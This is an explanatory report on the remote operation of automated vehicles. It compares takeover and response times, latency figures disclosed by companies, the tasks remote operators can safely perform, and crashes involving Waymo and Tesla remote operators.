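Researchers have timed drivers in partly automated cars far more often than they have timed remote operators. These drivers may look away from the road until the car tells them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

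Two studies measured this more directly for remote operators. Scholtz and colleagues (2004), cited by Mutzenich, used field trials of off-road robot vehicles to estimate how long an operator needed to understand the situation after the vehicle requested help. In the Karlsruhe study, volunteers watched six recorded street scenes, including junctions, narrow streets and roadworks. They answered on a touchscreen by classifying the obstacle, drawing a path round it or tapping a series of points for the car to follow. Timing ran from when they accepted a request until they sent the answer.

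| People timed | End of the measurement | Average time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers | Taking over | 1.1 s | Liang and colleagues |
| Drivers in 520 cases from earlier research | Taking over | 2.7 s (0.7 to 19.8 s) | Liang and colleagues |
| Drivers who had been playing on a tablet | Taking over | 5 to 8 s | Mutzenich |
| Viewers of driving videos | Placing the other cars | 7 to 20 s | Mutzenich |
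| Remote assistants | Classifying the obstacle | 28 s | Nick and colleagues |
| Remote assistants | Drawing a path | 34 s | Nick and colleagues |
| Remote assistants | Tapping points | 36 s | Nick and colleagues |
| Robot operators told the cause | Understanding the situation | 29 s | Mutzenich |
| Robot operators not told the cause | Understanding the situation | 162 s | Mutzenich |

The in-car times end when the driver first moves their hands or feet, whereas the remote times include understanding the scene and, in the Karlsruhe study, giving an answer. The table therefore does not show that a remote operator is ten times slower than a driver.

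The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a simulator study that Mutzenich managed, shows that people can take control of a car well before they understand the scene. Ninety-seven people read, ate, played Tetris or watched a film while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway for two to four minutes, then signalled them to take over. Those who had been using a phone took over quickly, but often kept using it while they drove. Few people checked their mirrors, and most looked at the road ahead and the speedometer.

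The first self-driving feature approved in Britain gives the driver 10 seconds to take over. In one study, some people took longer, although the researchers had not told them about the limit and allowed them up to 30 seconds. Participants were slower and less consistent when the request to take over came at roadworks than when it came because a traffic jam had cleared. The difference was less than half a second, but a car at motorway speed covers about 15 m in that time.

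### Why the in-car times may understate the remote case

Drivers who have looked away from the road still know a good deal about it because they chose the route, can feel the car brake, and may have glanced up a minute earlier. A remote operator who connects without having monitored the drive has none of this information, and sees the scene on flat screens that make distance hard to judge.

Most in-car experiments also use simple roads. The British study used two motorway scenes, and each person drove eight times, so they soon knew what to expect. On a motorway, all traffic travels in the same direction and there are no pedestrians. Remote assistants, however, get requests from places that the vehicle's own software could not handle, which are likely to confuse people too.

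More traffic makes even simple takeovers slower. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Takeover times are also skewed, because most drivers respond quickly but some take much longer than the mean. A company that planned for the average operator would allow too little time for many requests.

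People take over faster when a collision is close, and Liang and colleagues cite research showing that drivers take longer when they have more time. The Karlsruhe volunteers were in no hurry, which makes remote operators look slower than they have to be. Some of their half minute was probably caution that they could have skipped in an emergency, at the risk of more mistakes.

The Karlsruhe times could therefore be too long or too short. The volunteers had only three practice trials, and their times fell as they worked through the 18 requests. Trained staff are probably faster, and Motional says its agents need only seconds to draw a path. However, the volunteers had a lot of help. A dashboard named the problem and showed the car on a satellite map, and the touchscreen displayed a simple plan of the road with the obstacle already marked. They also saw each scene three times, so two-thirds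 of the requests showed a scene they already knew. Nick and colleagues did not report whether the answers were correct.

### Losing attention during a long watch

A remote operator who watches the vehicle all the time doesn't have to understand the scene from scratch when a problem arises, but people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this loss of attention the vigilance decrement.

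Monitoring a good automated vehicle is a similar task. Nearly everything the monitor sees is normal, and the better the vehicle drives, the less often the monitor has anything to do. A monitor who is looking at the screen when a child steps into the road may still react late. Experiments seldom last long enough to show this. In the British simulator study, the self-driving periods lasted no more than four minutes, and Nick and colleagues say that their 18 requests were too few to show the effects of fatigue.

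Attention also narrows quickly within a single scene. In eye-tracking studies that Mutzenich cites, people watching a driving video after a takeover request divided their attention equally between the road ahead and the mirrors for the first 2 to 4 seconds, then looked at the rear-view mirror less and less.

### When operators step in without being needed

Monitors can also make the opposite mistake and intervene when the vehicle would have managed alone. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch 3, 5, 7 or 9 simulated automated vehicles at once, for 15 minutes at a time. They had to decide when a stopped vehicle needed help and then hand it to another operator.

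Each vehicle's video picture had a coloured border. The border was green while the vehicle was moving and turned amber after the vehicle had stood still for 10 seconds, if the software expected the stop to be temporary. It turned red if the software could not tell whether the vehicle would be able to move again. A timer showed how long the vehicle had been standing, and a text message gave the reason.

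Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert once in each 15-minute session. People intervened significantly more often without the alert, whether or not the vehicle needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help. They conclude that people feel an urge to act when a vehicle is stopped, and that the alert reassures them that waiting is reasonable.

This reassurance has a drawback, because with the alert people also stepped in less often when they should have. The alert's absence may also not be the only reason people were more suspicious without it. The border did not change colour, so it probably stayed green, the colour for a moving vehicle, while the timer showed that the vehicle had stopped. That contradiction alone could have made people suspicious. The missing alert also always came in the last event for that vehicle, when people had been watching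 for most of the session.

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, during stops that averaged 45 seconds. People understood the street well enough but could not see inside the car to tell whether the passengers were making progress, and one participant said they began to suspect a fault.

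### Switching between vehicles

Companies save money if one person can look after several vehicles, but each switch repeats part of the work of starting cold, because the operator has to build up a picture of a new street. Operators may also carry over details by mistake, such as forgetting to check for oncoming traffic after helping a car on a one-way street. Nick and colleagues list the mental burden of switching between tasks and situations as a question for future research, so there is no reliable figure for remote operators of road vehicles. Mutzenich cites research on robots in which operators stopped all other work for up to 30% of their time to build or rebuild their awareness.

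An operator who looks at nine vehicles in turn for 2 seconds each goes 16 seconds between looks at any one of them. A car at 50 km/h travels about 220 m in that time. Each look is also much shorter than the 7 to 20 seconds that Lu's viewers needed to locate the other cars. The operator could notice that a vehicle has stopped, but could hardly keep track of the cyclists around it.

Answering requests has a similar limit, because they can start to queue long before an operator is busy all the time. In Bogg and Birrell's simulation, each vehicle had a stop that might need help about once every 10 minutes, so nine vehicles produced almost one a minute. If the same person had also solved each problem in 30 seconds, they would have been busy about 45% of the time. With requests arriving at random, more than a third would have come while they were still working on another. Bogg and Birrell chose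 this rate to keep participants engaged, and real vehicles may need help much less often.

### Whether replays, summaries and questions shorten the time

Better interfaces could spare operators from having to work everything out from the live video. A vehicle could send a replay of the last few seconds, a summary of why it stopped, or a specific question. Graf designed two displays for when a vehicle requests a takeover, and software that shows the operator what triggered the request or might soon trigger one.

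The robot trials are the strongest evidence that this kind of help works. Operators needed 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds when it gave no cause. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because problems the software can identify are likely to be easier for people too. Still, the gap of more than two minutes suggests that operators spend much of a cold start looking for the problem.

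A narrower question seems to save less time once operators know what the problem is. In Karlsruhe, one group of requests only asked volunteers to press a button to say whether the way was free, or the obstacle was fixed or moving. The volunteers found this significantly less demanding than drawing a path or tapping points. They were also 5 to 8 seconds faster, but that difference could have been due to chance. Answering still took them 28 seconds, though pressing a button takes only one or two. They probably spent most of the rest looking at the scene and deciding, unless they let the recorded clip run on before answering.

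A specific question also directs the operator's attention to one thing. The question in Austin was whether the object ahead was a school bus with active signals, and the agent gave a short, wrong answer. An operator asked whether a lorry is parked may answer correctly without noticing the person behind it. A specific question shortens the task by leaving out parts of the scene, which is safe only if the vehicle can handle those parts itself.

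People tend to follow a vehicle's summary of the scene. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, participants intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle's message included a request for help, and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Following the summary allows quick decisions when the software is right. But a vehicle often needs help because its software has misinterpreted the scene, and a summary from the same software may contain the same mistake. An operator can check the summary against the video, but this uses up some of the time the summary saved.

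A replay does not depend on the software's interpretation, and it can show things that the live picture cannot, such as a lorry driver getting out and walking away. But after watching it, the operator has to look at the live picture again because the street has changed. Playing it faster saves time but makes it harder to judge how fast people are moving. Replays therefore suit stopped vehicles when the operator needs to know what happened earlier. For information about the passengers, participants in Bogg and Birrell's experiment suggested a camera inside the car or regular updates, which would have told them what they needed to know without a replay.

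Graf's software can flag a possible cause of a request before the vehicle has stopped, so the operator could also start studying the scene while the vehicle is still driving. Liang and colleagues propose a similar system for drivers in the car, which would predict how long the driver needs, add a margin and send the request that far ahead. They found that more time helps only up to a point, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

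A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would have to send its request about 420 m before the problem to give a remote operator 30 seconds. It could do this for roadworks already on its map, but not for a police officer who has just stepped into the junction to direct traffic.

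## Which interventions the limits rule out

A remote operator can prevent a crash only if the command takes effect before the time budget runs out. Five delays use up that budget:

video delay + time to understand + time to decide + command delay + vehicle response

Suppose a car is doing 30 mph (13.4 m/s) on a dry street when a person steps out from behind a parked lorry and stays in its path. With emergency braking at 8 m/s², the car stops in 11 m. If the person appears d metres ahead, the budget is:

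B = d/v − v/(2a)

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. The first term is the time the car would take to reach the person at speed v, and the second is the time it would take to cover its braking distance at that speed. The budget is 1.0 s if the person appears 25 m ahead, but only 0.3 s at 15 m.

### One pedestrian, two operators

The time an operator needs depends mainly on whether they were already watching the car. For a watching operator, the best case in the table combines the Munich Audi on LTE with the 0.58 s that volunteers in Hoffmann and colleagues' study took to react to clear video. The ordinary case combines the Luxembourg car with an assumed reaction time of one second.

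For an operator who was not watching the scene before connecting, the best case is 7 s, the low end of the time Lu's viewers needed to work out where the surrounding cars were. The ordinary case is 28 s, the time the Karlsruhe volunteers took to classify an obstacle. Understanding and deciding share a row because the experiments did not time them separately. The command delay and the vehicle's response also share a row for that reason.

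| | Watching, best case | Watching, ordinary | Cold, best case | Cold, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video delay | 0.14 s | 0.19 s | 0.14 s | 0.19 s |
| Understanding and deciding | 0.58 s | 1.0 s | 7 s | 28 s |
| Command delay and vehicle response | 0.10 s | 0.31 s | 0.10 s | 0.31 s |
| Total | 0.8 s | 1.5 s | 7.2 s | 28.5 s |
| Distance covered before braking | 11 m | 20 m | 97 m | 380 m |
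| Distance covered before stopping | 22 m | 31 m | 108 m | 390 m |

If the person appears 25 m ahead, the watching operator stops the car about 3 m short in the best case. In the ordinary case, the car hits the person at about 23 mph. The best case is probably optimistic, because Hoffmann's volunteers were not steering and real brakes may respond more slowly than the Audi's steering.

An operator who connects without having watched the scene beforehand is still studying it when the car hits the person. Seven seconds may overestimate the time needed for this hazard, because the operator can brake for a person in the middle of the picture without first locating every car on the street. But even drivers sitting in the car need 2.7 s on average to take over, and the car covers 36 m in that time.

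It is also unclear why the operator would connect at all, since the car's software can brake without asking anyone if it has detected the person, and has no reason to send a request if it has not. Warnings from the car can also come very late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports road tests in which two cars with driver assistance asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

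BSI's guidance expects a remote operator to match the situation awareness and response time of a safety driver taking control in the car, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness*. An operator who connects to a moving car without having monitored it beforehand cannot meet that expectation.

Automatic braking needs far less time than a remote operator. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites measurements at 120 km/h in which an automated system took about 170 ms to sense that it had to brake, and the brakes took about another 200 ms. Human drivers took about 700 ms to sense and respond. With the automated system's times, a car at 30 mph would stop in about 16 m. If a person appeared 15 m ahead, the car would hit them at about 10 mph, compared with about 24 mph under the best-case remote operator.

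NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a crash in Santa Monica in which a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. In a statement quoted by Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Waymo said its car hit the child at under 6 mph and estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have done so at about 14 mph.

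These are the company's own figures, but they leave little room for delay. A driver who slowed from 17 to 14 mph at 8 m/s² would have braked for only about 1.2 m. At 17 mph, a car travels 1.8 m during the Munich Audi's 0.24 s loop delay alone. An equally attentive remote driver would therefore have hit the child without braking.

### Verdicts on seven tasks

Most tasks that companies give remote operators are less urgent than braking for a child. The table applies the same calculation to seven tasks. The conditions are approximate because they combine results from different vehicles and volunteers.

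| Task | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking at road speed | Ruled out for an operator who connects on request, and unreliable for one who is watching | Time to understand, then loop delay |
| Evasive steering | Ruled out | Loop delay, because a swerve needs several corrections |
| Judging a gap in an unprotected turn or merge | Possible if the operator approves the manoeuvre and the vehicle chooses the moment | Judging speed and distance on a screen |
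| Full-time remote driving at road speed | Possible up to about 30 mph for trained drivers on approved streets, with a steady loop delay below about 0.3 s and a vehicle that can stop safely by itself | The slowest moments of the connection and lost links |
| Moving a stopped car at walking pace | Feasible if the operator can see the ground around the car | Blind spots and hidden obstacles |
| Drawing a path round an obstacle | Feasible if the car has stopped and checks the path as it drives | Changes in the scene while the operator draws |
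| Answering a question about a sign | Feasible if the car can wait | Whether the answer is right |

At 30 mph, an operator who has no room to brake gains nothing by swerving. Moving 2 m sideways at a hard 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s, or 12 m of road, while braking to a standstill takes 11 m. The steering also has to turn some distance before the car moves aside, which took about 0.9 s in the first Luxembourg tests. With ordinary delays, the car would therefore travel 28 m before the swerve properly began. The operator then has to straighten the wheel half a second before seeing on the screen what the first movement did.

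### Gaps in traffic

Delay matters less in a turn across oncoming traffic, because the car starts from a standstill and the operator can see the traffic coming. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs about 3.5 s to travel the roughly 12 m across the oncoming lane. An oncoming car at 30 mph travels 46 m in that time. Half a second of loop delay adds only 7 m to the gap the operator needs.

Misjudging the other car's speed causes a larger error. If the operator assumes the car is doing 30 mph and it is doing 36, it travels 9 m farther than expected. Viewers in Lu's study needed at least 20 s to judge how fast other cars were moving relative to their own.

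Merging from the hard shoulder onto a motorway is much harder. While a car accelerates from rest to 65 mph at 2 m/s², a car approaching at a steady 65 mph gains about 210 m on it, so the gap has to be at least that long unless the approaching driver slows down. On a camera like the ones on Kuczma and colleagues' test vehicle, a car 210 m away is between 4 and 5 pixels wide, so image resolution becomes inadequate for the operator before latency becomes too long.

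An operator who connects with no prior view of the scene can still help by telling the car that it may turn left at a junction where the lights have failed. The car then waits for a gap and decides when to go. Telling it to go immediately would be dangerous, because another car at 30 mph travels 94 m in the 7 s the operator spends looking.

Evidence from real streets also suggests that remote drivers have the most trouble at junctions. In Las Vegas, Vay's safety drivers took over from trainees 183 times, most often (38%) because the trainee responded late or not at all to other road users or obstacles. Hans and Adamy found that two-thirds of these cases happened at junctions, and 61% at below 6 mph. A vehicle travels only a short distance during the delay at that speed, so misjudging the other vehicles is a more likely cause than the delay.

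### Driving remotely all the time

Remote drivers at road speed also have to brake for pedestrians. With the Luxembourg car's delay and a one-second reaction time, a remote driver would have to drive at about 23 mph to stop within 22 m, the distance the best-case operator needs at 30 mph.

Vay's trainees averaged 13 mph. Overall, safety drivers intervened about once every 78 km because of the remote driver's mistakes. This rate fell steeply during each driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. Drivers with less than 200 km of experience stopped too late for a sign or red light about once every 165 km, compared with about once every 1,270 km for those with more experience.

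When the novices stopped late for signs and lights, they had nearly always seen the signal and called it out, but then braked too late or too gently, so better video would have done little to prevent these late stops. In interviews reported in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, 58% of remote drivers described braking as a challenge, and they blamed the missing pedal feel and the difficulty of judging distance and speed.

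Hans and Adamy say they cannot tell whether the mistakes would have led to crashes without a safety driver. The results show that training works and that a practised remote driver can cover long distances on slow streets in daylight, but not that remote driving is as safe as driving from inside the car.

### Moving a stuck car slowly

With the ordinary operator delay of 1.5 s, a vehicle travelling at 2 mph stops within about 1.4 m. At 9 mph it needs 8 m, even with firm braking. Three Tesla crashes suggest that driving slowly removes most of the danger from delay but not the danger from a poor view.

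Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes involving Tesla's remote operators. In July 2025, an operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, an operator was helping a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. All three cars were moving slower than 10 mph, the maximum Tesla allows for remote driving according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

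Delay can hardly explain the collision with the stump, since the car could have stopped in about a metre and a half if the operator had seen it. Delay may have contributed to the collisions with the fence and the barricade, which are easier to see and were hit at 8 or 9 mph, but the crash reports do not show whether it did. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports only cover collisions, and Tesla does not publish how often its operators move cars without hitting anything.

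### Drawing a path

Drawing a path for the car to follow takes the operator's reactions out of the control loop. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), operators helped a real car with passengers on board by marking points for it to follow. Planning took an average of 21 s and the drive another 51 s. This was slower overall than direct control with a steering wheel, which took about 57 s and had no separate planning stage. The extra time matters little when the car is already stopped, except that it holds up the traffic behind.

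The operator could also press an emergency stop button, which started a safe stop within about 70 ms. A vehicle at 30 mph travels less than a metre in that time, but the operator still needs time to see the danger and reach for the button.

Cummings and colleagues, cited in *Introducing ROADS* (2025), warn that it would be unsafe to make a remote operator take over at high speed within seconds. *Introducing ROADS*, which compares ways to guide automated vehicles through roadworks, and *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) both favour guiding the vehicle over driving it remotely.

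### Matching the method to the cause of the stop

*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) examined which of these methods would get a stopped vehicle moving again. It started from 2,629 disengagements of automated driving systems that companies had reported to the California authorities. At least 79% had causes that a remote operator could in principle resolve, such as failures to detect objects or plan a path. Another 10% were caused by faulty actuators and software, which an operator cannot resolve.

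They then compared six methods. In direct control, the operator steers and sets the speed. Shared control works the same way, except that the vehicle overrides commands that would cause a collision. In trajectory guidance, the operator sets a path and speed for the vehicle to follow. In waypoint guidance, the operator marks points, and the vehicle checks them and plans its own movement. In collaborative planning, the vehicle suggests paths and the operator picks one. In perception modification, the operator corrects the vehicle's model of its surroundings, for example by deleting an obstacle that does not exist.

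Eight experts from research and industry watched simulated videos of five stops and ranked the methods for each.

| Why the vehicle stopped | Experts' first choice | Experts' last choice |
|---|---|---|
| It detected a false obstacle in a one-way street | Perception modification | Shared control |
| It reached roadworks missing from its map | Shared control | Perception modification |
| It gave way to a badly parked car at a junction | Perception modification | Trajectory guidance |
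| A parked vehicle blocked its lane beside a solid centre line | Perception modification and collaborative planning (tied) | Trajectory guidance |
| It found no gap for a left turn across a busy lane | Shared control | Perception modification |

The experts preferred remote assistance when the problem was static, clearly visible and easy to define, and remote driving when the scene kept changing, the operator had to negotiate with other road users, or the solution required several decisions. Half of them thought perception modification could not solve the left turn, because the vehicle had not misperceived anything.

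Brecht and colleagues rank shared control first overall because it works for many kinds of stop. They recommend offering it together with collaborative planning and perception modification.

This advice conflicts with the time sum for the left turn, where the scene changes fastest. The experts chose remote driving for that turn, yet they ranked shared control fifth out of six for coping with an unstable network. Shared control is a reasonable choice there only if the connection is good at that moment and the onboard collision check works. Nobody drove in the workshop, so the rankings are based on expert opinion rather than measured delays or crashes.

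If a car has stopped for an obstacle that does not exist, the collision checks in shared control will stop the operator from driving through it. Brecht and colleagues say the operator must then be able to overrule the car's perception, but doing so removes the protection that made shared control attractive.

### Advice about a scene that has changed

By the time a remote assistant's answer reaches the vehicle, the scene has changed. Waymo says an answer takes seconds on average. In 10 s, a person walks about 14 m and a cyclist at 5 m/s covers 50 m. Network latency adds little to the delay. Waymo's one-way latency is about 150 ms to its American centres and 250 ms to those abroad, and the cyclist travels only half a metre in the extra 100 ms.

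The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that a delay of this size could make the difference between a safe manoeuvre and a tragedy when a vehicle needs guidance to escape a life-threatening situation. It also acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. If a situation is so urgent that 100 ms matters, a remote operator cannot help in time, because a person needs seconds to answer. Latency figures are therefore a poor guide to the safety of assistance, though they matter a great deal for remote driving.

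The companies reply that the vehicle checks the scene again before acting. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's letter to Senator Markey says the car runs a check at the moment of execution and will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. May Mobility's letter adds that its system blocks expired commands.

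Waymo says in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. It also describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. This is good evidence that the car's check on suggested routes can work, but Waymo chose the example.

The check is weakest when an operator has told the car to ignore a false obstacle, because the car may then also ignore a person who walks into the same spot. Brecht and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how long such a correction should stay valid. A cautious design would limit it to one object and a few seconds, and cancel it as soon as the sensor readings changed.

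### The wrong answer in Austin

The school bus case in Austin, where a Waymo car passed the bus because an agent wrongly answered "No" to its question, tests the companies' reply. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was coming the other way on a clear, dry morning and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus before the Waymo car sent its question, and another passed before the agent answered.

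Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. The NTSB's notice does not mention latency, which is an unlikely explanation because the stop arms were still out when the car set off. A picture several seconds old would probably have shown them too. Poor video or a mistake by the agent is a more likely cause.

A check for obstacles also would not have caught a mistake about what the signals meant. The car was in the left-hand eastbound lane, with at least one lane between it and the bus, and other traffic had just driven past. If the road ahead was clear, the path was safe in the sense Motional's check requires. Driving it was still illegal, because Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped while the signals are on.

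The law protects children crossing the road near a stopped bus, whom onboard sensors may detect only late. A child who runs out from behind the bus gives an approaching car as little warning as the child in Santa Monica did. After the wrong answer, the car could still have braked for a child it saw, but waiting would also have protected a child it saw too late.

Remote assistants are probably not the only cause of such violations. Blad reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and that the violations continued after the company updated its software in a December 2025 recall. The reports do not give the number that involved an agent's answer. In November 2026, US regulators opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School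 Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

A better safeguard would account for which mistake does more harm. The wrong "no" sent the Waymo car past a bus with children boarding, when a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. The car could ask a second agent to confirm any answer that cancels a stop it has already made. In Austin, the extra seconds would not have mattered, because the law required the car to wait anyway.

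## What companies and laws allow

American companies decide for themselves whether to add a safeguard such as a second agent, because no federal standards governed remote assistance when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported its findings in March 2026. Markey had sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. They answered in letters between 17 February and 26 March, and some later gave Senate staff more figures.

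All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo's staffing gives only a loose upper limit on how often its agents help. According to its letter, about 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, which together drive over 4 million miles a week. That is about 11,800 agent hours a week. If each answer took 28 seconds, like those of the Karlsruhe volunteers, the agents could give at most about 1.5 million answers, or one every 2.7 miles. The real number of answers must be lower because agents spend part of their time waiting, but it could be anywhere from slightly to a hundred times lower.

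### The latency figures

The first two companies in the table published latency figures in their letters. The other figures, and May Mobility's worst case, come from correspondence with Senate staff.

| Company | Reported latency | Missing from the published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to US centres, 250 ms to centres abroad (median, one way) | Worst case |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms from the vehicle, 500 ms at worst | How often latency exceeds 140 ms |
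| Nuro | 200 ms one way | Worst case, and any difference between directions |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | Worst case |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Typical latency |
| Aurora | None | Everything |
| Tesla | None | Everything |

These figures are hard to compare because the companies do not say where their measurements begin and end. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit information, but does not say whether that includes delays from the camera, the encoder and the screen. Those stages took most of the 193 ms between lens and screen on the Luxembourg car. Motional's two figures look like a video delay and a command delay, which would explain why they differ so much. If Waymo's 150 ms covers only the network, its agents may see an older picture than Motional's do.

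The reported worst cases need even more caution. About 1% of the pings in the German drive tests took longer than a second, and video in Minneapolis fell up to 4 seconds behind. A fleet that drives all day will encounter such delays, so 333 ms or 500 ms can hardly be the longest that occurred. Each figure may be a percentile, or the delay at which the company ends the session. A regulator would need to know which, and how often vehicles reach it.

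Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than network distance. It said its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. This is plausible within one country, since light in fibre covers 1,000 miles in about 8 ms. But Arizona and the Philippines are about 12,000 km apart, and light in fibre takes about 60 ms to cover that distance. Distance therefore accounts for more than half of the extra 100 ms to Waymo's centres abroad, and no network improvement can remove that part of the delay.

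### The comparison with 300 ms

The Senate report compares these figures with research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. That research is a 2019 simulator experiment by Neumeier and colleagues, in which the 300 ms was delay added to the round trip. The companies' figures are mostly for one direction. If latency is the same both ways, Waymo's round trip is 300 ms in the US and 500 ms abroad, and Motional's is 380 ms. The comparison therefore makes the companies' latencies look safer than they would be if the companies drove their cars remotely.

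But six of the seven companies say their operators do not drive. The 300 ms finding comes from an experiment on continuous steering, and a remote assistant who approves a path does not steer. Of the seven, only Tesla lets its operators drive in a way the finding could apply to, and it gave no latency figure.

For remote assistance, the network adds little to the wait. If Waymo's average answer time, "a matter of seconds", were 10 seconds, moving the agent from Michigan to the Philippines would add about 2%. Limiting how old the agent's picture of the road can be when the vehicle acts on the answer would cover delays from slow networks, slow operators and queues for a free agent. May Mobility already blocks expired commands, but does not say when a command expires.

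### What operators may do

The letters also describe how much control each company gives its operators, and what the vehicle does without them.

| Company | What the operator may do | What the vehicle does if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car a short distance, and drive it as a last resort | Not stated |
| Waymo | Advise and suggest paths; a special team can also move a stopped car at 2 mph | Drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
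| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | Can keep driving by itself or pull over |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths, or direct the car to stop | Moves to a safe position or keeps the one it has, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if nobody answers |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest alternatives | Not stated |

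Tesla's operators may take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the same letter, Tesla says direct control starts only from a standstill. The car checks the connection quality and its own condition before it accepts commands. Tesla describes direct control as a last resort that avoids waiting for a first responder or employee to come and move the car.

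Tesla offers no evidence for choosing a 10 mph limit. With the ordinary operator delay of 1.5 s, a car at that speed needs about 9 m to stop under firm braking. The limit makes serious injury less likely, but it does not prevent an operator from hitting something that comes into view a car's length ahead.

Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped partly in the travel lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the US can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. The agent does not steer continuously, so the delay cannot make the car weave. Covering 10 m at 2 mph takes about 11 seconds, in which an approaching car at 65 mph travels more than 300 m. The low speed protects against the operator's mistakes, but on a busy road it also leaves the car exposed to other drivers' mistakes for longer. Waymo had not used the tool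 outside training by February 2026, so there is no record of how well it works.

### Rules for a lost link

None of the letters states how long the connection can be interrupted before the vehicle reacts. The European test requirements described earlier call for a safety stop when driving commands arrive 150 ms late, but a vehicle that drives itself can safely wait longer.

The timer matters more for Tesla. At 10 mph, a car that took half a second to notice a broken link would travel 2.2 m under the operator's last command. Tesla's automated driving system might then take over, but it had already failed to get the car out of that place. Tesla may well have a rule for this, since its system checks the connection before accepting commands, which suggests that its engineers considered the problem. But Tesla left its internal policies out of its letter as trade secrets.

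Cars that can pull over without help do not need an operator to avoid a collision, but they do depend on operators to finish some trips and to get out of other people's way. The Senate office is therefore only partly right to read the pull-over rules as a sign that the vehicles depend on timely information from operators. Motional says it brings its cars to a safe state as a precaution and to keep track of its fleet. During the San Francisco power cut, however, cars that had stopped safely blocked streets because a queue of requests went unanswered.

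### Crashes under direct remote control

Tesla's crash reports contain the only American examples in these sources of a robotaxi hitting something while a remote operator drove it. Besides the crashes into the fence, the barricade and the tree stump, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes two more from August 2026. In Dallas, a Model Y had stopped between a concrete mixer lorry and a parked SUV. The operator moved it forward and touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, an operator driving through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster hit the dumpster at about 1 mph. Neither car had passengers, and both crashes caused only property damage.

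| Date | Place | Object hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

All five crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit, three of them at or below 2 mph, the speed at which Waymo's tool moves a car. A lower limit would have made the first two crashes milder and might have prevented them, but it would not have helped with the other three.

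Delay can still matter in very tight spaces. At 0.4 mph, a car moves 9 cm during a loop delay of half a second, and 27 cm if the operator also takes a second to react. A car wedged between a lorry and an SUV may have less room than that. The operator also has to use camera images to judge gaps of a few centimetres beside the car, which is probably the harder problem. Onboard sensors that stop the car before contact would address both problems.

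Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was on board during the earlier crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026, but the monitor's presence did not prevent them. Both times the monitor had asked for remote help and may have had little reason to expect the remote operator to make a mistake.

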